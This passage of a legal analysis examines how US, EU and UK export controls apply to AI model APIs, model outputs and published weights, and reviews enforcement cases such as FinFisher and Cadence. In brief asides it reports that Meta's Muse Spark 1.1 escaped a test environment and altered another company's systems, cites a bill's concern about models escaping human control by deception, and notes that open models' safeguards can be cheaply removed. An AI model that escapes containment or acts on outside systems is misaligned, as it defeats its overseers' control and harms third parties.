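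This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, in which BIS decided that a cloud provider was not the exporter of its users' results. But an AI company differs from that provider in an important way, because its model writes the answer, whereas the cloud provider returned the output of the customer's own program. The institute's view is therefore the better one for a chatbot, but a provider could reasonably point out that BIS has told the industry something else and has not corrected that advice.

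The theory about answers still wouldn't support the June order. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual outputs or identify any controlled item those outputs would help develop. The letter applied to the two models themselves. Stopping all access because of answers a model might give would control potential access, which BIS said in 2016 is not a release.

The institute's test also shows little about catch-alls, because it concerned information on a government list, which needs authorisation whatever the customer wants it for. If an answer doesn't relate to anything on a list, an end-use control applies only when the provider knows about the prohibited use or has received a notice, and a provider with millions of users seldom knows what any of them is doing.

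Applying the list rules to every answer would also restrict safety work. An article on Lawfare in December 2025 pointed out that even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponise anthrax may require authorisation under the arms rules. People who test models for such dangers have these conversations as part of their job. The Law Reform Institute saw a related risk inside the laboratories, where foreign employees may use models that are more capable than the public versions and don't yet have all their safeguards.

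### Controls on services

Section 744.6 of the EAR is a more promising way for American law to cover API access, because it restricts what US persons may do for certain foreign weapons programmes, whether or not the service counts as an export. In 2009 BIS told the cloud company that it would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS confirmed in 2016 that the EAR generally does not control services, and that the only two exceptions are this one and servicing items involved in a violation.

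*Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists this control on US persons among the existing export control tools for AI. In its 2025 statement on AI chips, BIS applied the same idea to US persons who support the training of models for weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence.

The test suits an API better than a sale of weights. The cloud company in 2009 could not see what its customers were running, but an AI provider can read prompts and often uses classifiers to look for dangerous ones. If an account asks week after week for help with the guidance system of an Iranian missile, the provider may know that its service is assisting a missile programme. Deliberately ignoring the evidence would not protect it, because BIS can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

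Most customers would be unaffected, so the section could not have supported the June order. Anthropic did not know that its foreign customers in general were working on weapons or for intelligence services. Lutnick did not cite the section.

Sanctions could also be used to restrict API access. The Treasury Department's measures against Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But the statute behind most American sanctions protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the order, made that argument in its complaint. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" notice, so it could not have copied the Commerce Department's letter.

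### The EU and Britain

The EU's definition of an export is broader than the American one in that it includes making software or technology "available in an electronic form" to people outside the Union. On its ordinary meaning, this does not require anyone to open the file. If a developer in Paris puts its weights in a shared folder and gives a colleague in Singapore permission to download them, it has probably already exported them. Under the American rule, the developer would not have exported them until the colleague actually obtained access.

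The words are harder to apply to an API, because the regulation does not define "available". The better reading seems to be that software is made available only when the customer can obtain a copy, since the phrase belongs to a provision about transmitting software and technology. On this reading, a customer who can use a model but never obtain a copy has received a service. A broader reading would treat a program as available to anyone who can use it online, so a European company that offers its model to customers in Brazil would be exporting software. The narrower reading, however, leaves the EU without an obvious way to stop API access by a customer it considers dangerous.

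The lawmakers expected the cloud to cause problems, and in the regulation's preamble they called for general or global licences, or harmonised interpretations, for certain transmissions such as those to a cloud. Until an interpretation is agreed, national authorities have to apply the regulation's wording on their own. A Dutch official works directly from the EU text, and a German official gets little extra help from national law, because Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act defines an export in very similar terms.

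Kolja Brockmann, in SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, observes that many states are unsure how their national export controls should apply to AI models. They also differ in how strictly they apply tests such as "specially designed". A company with offices in Amsterdam and Munich could therefore get different answers from Dutch and German authorities about whether access to the same API is an export.

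In the EU, a model's answers are easier to classify than access to the model. The regulation covers sending technology by email or any other electronic means, which includes a reply that contains listed technology. EU law also makes it simpler to identify who is responsible. The exporter is whoever decides to transmit the technology or make it available, regardless of which side benefits most, and an AI company makes that decision when it chooses to run a service that replies to people abroad.

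EU rules on technical assistance may also apply. They cover advice, training and consulting by electronic means, which fairly describes a chatbot helping an engineer. Like section 744.6 in the United States, they can apply even when the service is not an export. They cover only help with listed items for a prohibited use, and only if the provider is aware of that use or has been told of it by the authorities. Advice on operating a listed machine tool in a missile factory could qualify.

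Britain kept the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation when it left the Union. That regulation also treats making software and technology available electronically as an export, so British law has the same ambiguity. *AI and Intellectual Property*, a paper from the barristers' chambers 3PB, argues more generally that Parliament and ministers designed the British rules for physical goods and human inventors. Under the military end-use rules, the government can give notice about unlisted software and technology, but a notice would cover API access only if the provider was transferring software or technology.

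### What new law would change

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill mainly aims to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips they are not allowed to buy. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, calls such rentals a dangerous loophole. Two senators from each party had introduced a bill of the same name in December 2025. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* with the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which would affect AI models very differently from each other.

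| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based or owned there, and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Means of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure, meaning rented computing power |
| Location of the user | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
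| Finding by the Commerce Secretary | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The House bill would give the Commerce Department most of the power it assumed in June. An unlisted model on a server in Virginia would be an item, and a foreign customer using it over the internet would have remote access to it. The bill would also cover the Canadian in Chicago, who is a foreign person in a different place from the server. It applies to "negligent" access too, so a provider could be liable for carelessly letting a foreign user in. The Commerce Secretary would have to find a serious risk and keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

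The Senate bill would not have covered Fable 5. Model weights are no longer on the Commerce Control List, and an API customer uses the provider's software rather than renting the hardware it runs on. The bill targets customers who rent chips to train dangerous models. Its examples include models that make it much easier to build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks automatically, or escape human control by deception. A company that downloaded open weights and ran them on rented American chips might be covered if its use of the chips had already shown a serious risk.

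The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and FDD Action listed both bills as pending on 25 June 2026. Congress could bypass a slow committee by using the annual defence bill, as it did to pass the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

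On 26 June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026), but it would not make renting computing power an export.

BIS has meanwhile restricted one service without new legislation. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* for the technology news site Nextgov. The 2009 opinion can stand, because BIS requires the licence for the hardware and has not called renting out computing power an export.

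The method requires an initial export, and API access from American servers involves none. Copying the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt could involve one. BIS has exempted properly encrypted transfers and storage in most countries since 2016, but the provider must decrypt the weights to run the model, and releasing them to foreign staff there could then require a licence if a control applied. If BIS saw an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use, it could notify the provider that the weights require a licence, and attach conditions on who may use the API in Frankfurt. This would control access by regulating the transfer of a file, which the law already covers.

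## What the controls can do once weights are published

When a company posts its weights on a public website, it makes them available to every kind of user in every country, and American export law largely stops applying to them. A company that instead copies its weights to a data centre in Frankfurt still decides who may use them.

### What counts as published

BIS's catch-alls cover items that are "subject to the EAR". Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations, unclassified software or technology leaves that category once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website that anyone can visit, handing it out at an open conference, or selling subscriptions to anybody who wants one is enough.

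An American developer would need a licence to email unpublished weights to a known Chinese military-intelligence unit, but not if the same weights were already on a public site. A notice from BIS would not change this, because BIS can only require a licence under those rules for items the regulations cover. The exclusion for published material applies whether weights are software or technology.

Harvard Law Review wrote that section 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" in June, because the exclusion applies to widely distributed software. That seems generous to Anthropic, because millions of people could use Fable 5 but none could obtain a copy. A developer that posts its weights has a much stronger claim to the exclusion.

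Whether weights count as published also depends on the licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, as Lawfare noted, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the file. Some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Such a term restricts use, but people can still pass the file on, so the weights probably still count as published. A licence that lets researchers have the weights but forbids them to share the file restricts dissemination, so those weights would stay under the EAR even if thousands of people had them.

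Some developers require users to fill out a form before downloading weights. If everyone who gives a name and email address gets access, the arrangement resembles a subscription open to all, and the weights are probably published. If the developer reviews each applicant and rejects some, the weights are probably not published and stay under export control. This gives developers an incentive not to screen users, even though a licensing office would want them to.

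Section 734.7 also applies regardless of who publishes the weights. On its wording, a thief who posts a laboratory's weights online removes them from the regulations as fully as the laboratory would by publishing them itself, although the theft and any earlier transfer abroad may still be crimes.

### The EU's public-domain notes

The EU's version of the exclusion is in Annex I, its control list. The General Software Note and the General Technology Note exempt software and technology "in the public domain" from the list. The test is again whether further dissemination is restricted, and copyright restrictions don't count.

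Both notes narrow only the list. Article 4, the catch-all for weapons and military uses, covers items that are not on the list. Neither it nor Article 5, on surveillance, excludes published material. Read literally, the regulation still treats published weights as a dual-use item, and an EU company that knows its customer will put them in a missile must tell its national authority before sending them.

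Another part of the same regulation supports the literal reading. Article 8 restricts technical assistance for prohibited end uses but expressly exempts passing on public-domain information. The lawmakers therefore knew how to exempt public-domain information from an end-use rule, and they didn't do so in Article 4.

However, the literal reading would let a published paper about a listed centrifuge part go anywhere without a licence, while a published manual for an unlisted pump might need one. A national authority could reasonably decide that lawmakers never intended this odd result.

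For published weights, the dispute has little practical effect. If the French government forbids a company in Lyon from emailing the weights to a drone maker in Myanmar, the drone maker can still download them from the company's website. The ban would matter more if the company had tuned the model for the drone maker, because the tuned weights would not be public.

### Encryption software and gun files

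BIS has narrowed the American exclusion twice. Under section 734.7(b), published encryption software in one list category stays under the EAR unless the publisher meets certain conditions. These used to include emailing BIS and the National Security Agency the web address of the source code. Since 2021 BIS has required that email only when the cryptography is non-standard.

Section 734.7(c) keeps files for making a gun under control if someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion into" a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A drawing that a gunsmith has to read and interpret still counts as published information.

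The gun rule is the closer precedent for weights, because weights are also files that machines use and people don't read. But BIS could define the controlled gun files by the object they produce, and a general-purpose model has no single product to define it by.

Both exceptions also depend on an entry in the control list. BIS could add a third exception for weights quickly because Congress exempted its export rules from the usual public comment requirement. It would first need an entry specifying which weights are covered. The only such entry it has written, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, left out published models, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

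### Helping a prohibited user

Section 744.6, the control on US persons, applies even when the item itself is not controlled. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids U.S. persons to "support" nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons without a licence, though in most cases the ban applies only to certain countries. It also covers support for military-intelligence users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries under the tightest American restrictions, such as Iran. Support includes moving items that are not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, and any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist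 or benefit" the prohibited use.

BIS considered published material when it wrote this section. The paragraph on advanced chips expressly leaves out information and software that section 734.7 excludes, but the paragraph on weapons and military intelligence does not. An American engineer who installs a freely downloadable Chinese model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit therefore needs a licence, although the unit can download the model without permission. An American cloud company that knowingly runs the model for the unit also needs one. BIS would review these licence applications with a presumption of denial.

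Section 744.6 does not cover ordinary armies. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed extending it to military end users, military production and intelligence services more widely, but the version in force in August 2026 did not include the change. An American consultant may therefore need no licence under this section to help a Chinese tank regiment set up a published model. He would still have to check sanctions, the arms rules and whether he was sending anything that isn't public.

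Controls on help from Americans are the part of US end-use law that remains most effective after weights are published. They depend on the American knowing whom he is helping, and they don't cover a foreign engineer in Beijing who does the same work.

### Whether publishing could itself need a licence

Officials would have more power if they could act before the weights are published, while BIS can still require a licence to export them.

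It is difficult to identify an export that the controls could apply to. Suppose a developer in California uploads its weights to an American hosting site. The upload never leaves the country. Foreigners can download the file only after the page goes public, and by then the weights are published, so the developer has never exported an item that is subject to the EAR.

If the server is in Ireland, the file crosses the border a moment before it becomes public, and a strict official might call that an export. It would be strange for the legality of publishing to depend on where the server is. Section 734.7 also lets an author send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to a foreign editor or conference organiser in order to publish it. Weights might fit that phrase, but a web host is neither an editor nor an organiser.

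BIS might do better with section 744.6. Under it, BIS can tell a US person that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" support for a prohibited use or user, even if the activity isn't an export. A letter telling Meta that posting a certain model could involve support for Chinese military intelligence would arguably fit that wording. The connection is plausible, since Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for intelligence work, although Meta's terms forbade military use. But the same reasoning would cover publishing a good chemistry textbook, and BIS has never used the section this way.

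EU law may give officials a firmer basis, because it treats making a file available to people outside the Union as an export, and uploading the file to a public site does that. An authority would still have to say that the weights are or may be intended for a prohibited use, which is hard when the developer intends them for everyone.

A licence requirement for uploading a file also restricts publication, and in the United States this raises the question of free speech.

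### Weights as speech

American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licences to post encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that source code can be speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The panel held the scheme unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or court review.

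The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing could take place, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit heard the case of an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code without a licence, but that he needed one to export the same programs in electronic form. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They added that the government may still regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest. They didn't decide whether the export rule met that test.

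*Defense Distributed v. US Department of State* (2016) arose after the State Department told a Texas company to take its gun files offline. The company asked the Fifth Circuit to suspend the ban while the case went on. The court refused, without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that the company would lose only time if it eventually won, whereas files put online in the meantime would stay there forever. The department settled in 2018, and several states sued to block the settlement. The rules that followed in 2020 included the gun files exception in section 734.7.

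*Bernstein* and *Junger* both rest on the fact that people read source code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

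Other lawyers start from the model's outputs. A Lawfare article argues that language models are models of "pure speech", so courts should apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to limits on them. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects both a model's outputs, because people have a right to receive information, and a company's choices about training data and guardrails, because these are editorial decisions. Those choices are reflected in the weights, although he isn't writing about weights specifically.

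Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* counters that a chatbot can give an opinion on the best Beatle that nobody at the company shares, so it is hard to see whose speech that opinion is. It accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

The First Amendment claim for weights looks weaker than the claim for source code, but it has some force because researchers publish weights so that others can study them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is open but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections even so. That advice seems right, and a private letter like Lutnick's would fall well short of it. The June order had no published criteria and no deadline for a decision, two of the faults the judges found in *Bernstein*.

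The government could still win in the short term. Published weights, like gun files, can't be recalled, so a judge who followed *Defense Distributed* might leave a ban in place for the years it takes to decide whether it is legal.

### Strong open models from China

Even a lawful rule against publication would bind only developers within reach of American or European law, and the strongest open-weight models come from China. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, though neither finished the institute's hardest range.

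Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Commerce restricted Mythos 5. Anyone in the world could then download a model with similar hacking ability and remove its safeguards.

Five months is about normal. In July the institute put the gap between the best open and closed models on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI reported an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

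These figures roughly measure what a control on American weights can achieve. Even if it works perfectly, it only delays access to an equivalent model, perhaps by half a year for a foreign military. That delay may help defenders a lot if they use it to fix their software.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Entity List. The listing restricts what others may send to the company but not what it gives away. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open model about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committee, removing the open model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing.

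The Chinese government could control these weights before publication and may do so. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Beijing would aim to protect China's position, so it might publish the models that help Chinese companies win customers and withhold those its own army finds useful.

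### What is left to control

Joe Khawam's argument that controls still work at the right chokepoints depends on finding something that a user of published weights can't copy. Computing power is the obvious candidate. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even with coarse rounding, so running it at a useful speed requires a server with several advanced chips. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the American chip rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users. Selling chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also involves additional licensing.

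Once weights are published, export controls on AI chips can still limit how many copies an adversary runs and whether it can train a better model. They do much less to stop it from running a single copy. An intelligence service needs only a few servers to run a hacking tool, and China makes its own AI chips.

Controls could also apply to hosting sites. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on dangerous open models is more practical than people think, because most users get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares the ban to gun laws, which he considers worth having even though they don't disarm every criminal. He accepts that offshore hosts and users are out of reach, and suggests working with China on narrow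 shared dangers such as biological weapons.

A ban on hosting a dangerous model would help public safety by keeping the model away from careless companies and casual criminals. It would be much less useful for export control, because the targets there are foreign armies, weapons programmes and intelligence services, which are the users most able to find a mirror site. Existing export rules would not support such a ban in any case, because the weights on hosting platforms are published.

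The catch-all controls still cover work that isn't public. If an American firm downloads an open model and tunes it on private data, it has made new weights, and sending them to a foreign arms maker is an ordinary export. So is sending unpublished software for running the model inside a weapon. A general-purpose model often needs this kind of work before an army can rely on it, and the firm selling the work usually knows its customer.

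The remaining opportunity to intervene is before release. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, argues against trying to keep published models from particular countries, because developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and people would still get around the controls. It recommends that developers assess each model's risks before release and give the most dangerous ones only to vetted researchers. This would treat foreign and domestic misuse alike and would not require a finding about anyone's end use.

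MacCarthy also wants models tested before release, and objects that the administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, escaped a test environment and altered another company's systems, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no reason why version 1.2 should face fewer checks, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

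### The American debate over Chinese models

Export controls have played a surprisingly small part in the US government's decisions about Chinese open models in the second half of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Uren thought new listings seemed certain. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had listed no open-weight developer over distillation.

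Officials reportedly considered sanctions and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). On 24 July, thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a statement against premature restrictions. They conceded that nobody can take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026), but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more valuable, but the argument about defenders does not depend on their commercial interests.

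Anthropic took a position between the two camps. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited, and wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale model copying, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The firm found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warned that restrictions could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated actors.

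Congress has concentrated on which models Americans use. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House committees' November report examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool. Its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components inside each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

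Almost all of these measures govern purchases and imports. They might protect an American power company from a flawed or hostile model, but they would not stop a missile laboratory in Iran from downloading one.

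## How end-use controls on software and technology have been enforced

To enforce a catch-all control on unpublished weights, an authority has to find out that a transfer happened, who received the file and what the exporter knew. The closest precedents are cases about spyware, chip-design software and engineering data, which are also transferred as files.

### Catch-all licences in the EU

European authorities rarely license exports of unlisted items. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states issued 18,549 individual licences for dual-use exports in 2024. In the data tables published with the report, licences for unlisted items add up to only 161, worth about €263 million. The Czech Republic issued the most, 48, while France's 13 accounted for more than half the value.

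The national figures are hard to compare. Germany issued 5,924 individual licences, more than any other state, yet reported none for unlisted items, and Spain marked the category "not applicable". Differences this large probably reflect how states record cases as much as how often they use the control.

Catch-all controls can also stop exports, so licences show only part of their effect. Member states refused 487 applications of all kinds in 2024, but the Commission does not say how many involved unlisted items. If an exporter gives up a sale after a call from the licensing office, the case may not appear in the statistics.

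Exporters do apply for licences to send listed technology abroad. In 2024 member states issued 416 individual licences for nuclear technology, worth €2.1 billion. The sellers are mostly established companies with long contracts and known customers, and they can look up the technology in Annex I. Member states recorded only one licence for technical assistance, the category that might cover a chatbot advising a foreign engineer, though France and the Netherlands supplied no figures. That licence was Italian and worth €11,000.

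The equivalent of 415 full-time staff administered the controls across 27 countries. Authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits and reported 270 infringements, up from 192 in 2023, and penalties rose from 122 to 144. The Commission doesn't separate software from goods, or catch-all cases from listed ones, so the increase can't be used to tell whether authorities are catching illegal transfers of files.

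### How little exporters have used Article 5

Article 5, the EU's catch-all for surveillance products, has been in force since September 2021. In 2024 it accounted for at most eight of the 320 applications that member states received to export cyber-surveillance items, or less than 3 per cent. The other 312 were for listed items, including 233 for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for intrusion software, which breaks into phones and computers. The remaining eight may have been for unlisted products.

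Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI wrote in October 2024 that exporters seemed unsure how to apply the control. The Commission published its guidelines that same week, so the guidelines could have affected only the last eleven weeks of the 2024 figures.

Another reason is that the most obvious spying tools were already on the control list, which has gained five categories of them since 2013. Article 5 was supposed to cover what remained, including products with ordinary civilian uses. Bromley and Maletta note that states had been unwilling to list such products because they feared disrupting the trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools, and a licensing officer may hesitate to issue a catch-all notice for the same reason. When Germany and Spain wanted to control systems that store intercepted data, they added those systems to their national lists.

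Surveillance companies rarely use the catch-all, even though they know far more about their customers than a chatbot developer does. This is a discouraging sign for a similar control on general-purpose models.

Outsiders can't easily check whether governments are applying the rules well. The 2024 applications covered 71 destinations, including Egypt, Libya and Turkmenistan, but the Commission lists destinations and product types separately, so readers can't tell which products were meant for which countries. Human Rights Watch criticised this practice, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. Member states approved 293 applications and refused 13 in 2024, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023.

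The regulation required the Commission to evaluate Article 5 after 10 September 2024. The Commission's June 2026 report gives no results, although Inside Telecom reported that an evaluation of the whole regulation was due in 2026.

### Spyware cases in Germany and France

The best-known European prosecution over exported software concerns FinFisher, a Munich group that made the spyware FinSpy for police and intelligence services. Once FinSpy is on a phone, its operator can track the owner, record calls and read messages. In summer 2017, FinSpy turned up on a Turkish website that imitated an opposition campaign and offered it as an app for protesters.

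Four organisations filed a criminal complaint in July 2019. One of them, the German civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), explains the evidence in *Illegal Spyware Exports*. Analysts examined the samples from Turkey and found that the company had produced that version after Europe began requiring licences for such software in 2015. The German government confirmed that it had licensed no exports of intrusion software since then. If the analysis was right, the copy in Turkey must have been exported without a licence.

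Prosecutors searched the companies' offices and the managers' homes in October 2020. Customs officers investigated, according to Andre Meister's *German Made State Malware Company FinFisher Raided*, published by the news site netzpolitik.org, another of the complainants. The prosecutors later seized the group's accounts, and the companies filed for insolvency in March 2022. In May 2023 the prosecutors charged four managers with deliberately breaking the licensing rules, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) by ECCHR, a human rights group that had joined the complaint. The prosecutors alleged that the FinFisher group had falsified export documents to hide the destination, and they had needed help from Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Romania, according to Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023).

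The charges came almost four years after the complaint and about six years after the alleged export. By then the investigation had put FinFisher out of business, although no court had judged the case.

FinSpy was a listed item, so the case did not depend on a catch-all. Prosecutors had to show that the software went to Turkey without a licence and that the managers meant to break the rules. Under a catch-all, they would also have had to prove what the managers knew about Turkey's plans for the software, unless the company had ignored a government notice.

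In 2007 the French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic across the country. The system was not on the EU's control list, which did not include internet surveillance systems until the end of 2014. The military catch-all didn't apply because the EU had lifted its arms embargo on Libya in 2004, and Article 5 did not yet exist. In 2011 two human rights groups complained to French prosecutors, accusing Amesys of complicity in torture because Libyan agents had used the system to find people whom they then tortured.

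Investigating judges brought charges in June 2021, nearly ten years later. They also charged managers of Nexa, a successor company, over the sale of a similar system to Egypt. In 2022 the Paris appeal court annulled the charges against Nexa and its managers. Complicity in torture is much harder to prove than a missing licence, because prosecutors have to connect the seller to particular crimes by the buyer's agents.

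The two cases suggest that prosecutors have a much simpler offence to prove when the item is on a control list. But even the FinFisher charges required a sample found on a Turkish website, the efforts of four campaigning organisations and cooperation between several countries.

### Cadence and the Chinese military university

The largest recent American case over exported software involved the buyer's identity. Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, counted among its customers the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List because it used American components in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

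Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues the same day that "export licenses will be required if sales are made". Sales continued without licences until September 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Staff of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary dealt with the university under its alias, Central South CAD Center. They installed hardware on campus, and university staff downloaded software and chip designs from Cadence's website. The department counted at least 59 illegal exports.

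Some employees hid this from the company's compliance staff. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the customer's real name only in Chinese characters. In 2019 an employee recalled a weekly email and resent it without its reference to the Chinese army. Sales staff earned commission for meeting their quotas.

Cadence dropped the alias as a customer in September 2020 but let it transfer its contracts to Phytium, a closely connected chip company. Cadence told investors that BIS subpoenaed it in February 2021 for records about certain Chinese customers. Cadence stopped supplying Phytium in March 2021 after an internal review. It is not public how BIS first became suspicious, but Cadence had not reported itself.

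In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. The criminal penalties totaled nearly $118 million, and BIS (2025) imposed a civil penalty of $95 million. After each agency credited payments made to the other, Cadence owed a little over $140 million. The civil penalty alone equals nearly a third of the $324 million in penalties that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, reported for 2025, so a yearly total can depend on one or two settlements.

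The Cadence case is the closest precedent for a private transfer of weights, because the licence requirement depended on who the customer was and much of the product was delivered by download. Cadence knew the rule from the first day, but an alias allowed the sales to continue for more than five years, and the case took another four years to settle.

The evidence came almost entirely from Cadence's own records, such as emails, a sales presentation and contracts that listed the university as the place of work. Prosecutors set the fine only 20 per cent below the legal maximum, partly because Cadence had not volunteered relevant messages or offered interviews with some employees in China.

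### Transfers by individuals

People have also gone to prison for passing on technology without shipping anything. John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with electrically charged gas. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the research, took project documents to China and had another one emailed to him there. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was restricted. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence. The technology was also a listed item, controlled under the arms export rules.

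The case against Jonathan Soong depended on who the end user was. He worked for a research association that licensed US Army flight-control software on behalf of NASA. He sold the software through an intermediary to hide the buyer, Beihang University in Beijing, which was on the Entity List for its work on rockets and drones. After NASA asked about its Chinese customers, the association conducted an investigation that discredited Soong's account, and it reported him. He was sentenced to 20 months in prison in 2023, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute the association.

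Soong was caught because a government agency supplied the software and asked who was buying it. Most AI model developers have no supplier that asks who their customers are.

BIS has few people to enforce end-use controls. In the early 2020s it had fewer than 200 special agents for the whole United States and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. Each year it carried out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign customer to see whether an item is there and being used as promised.

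### The letters to chip makers

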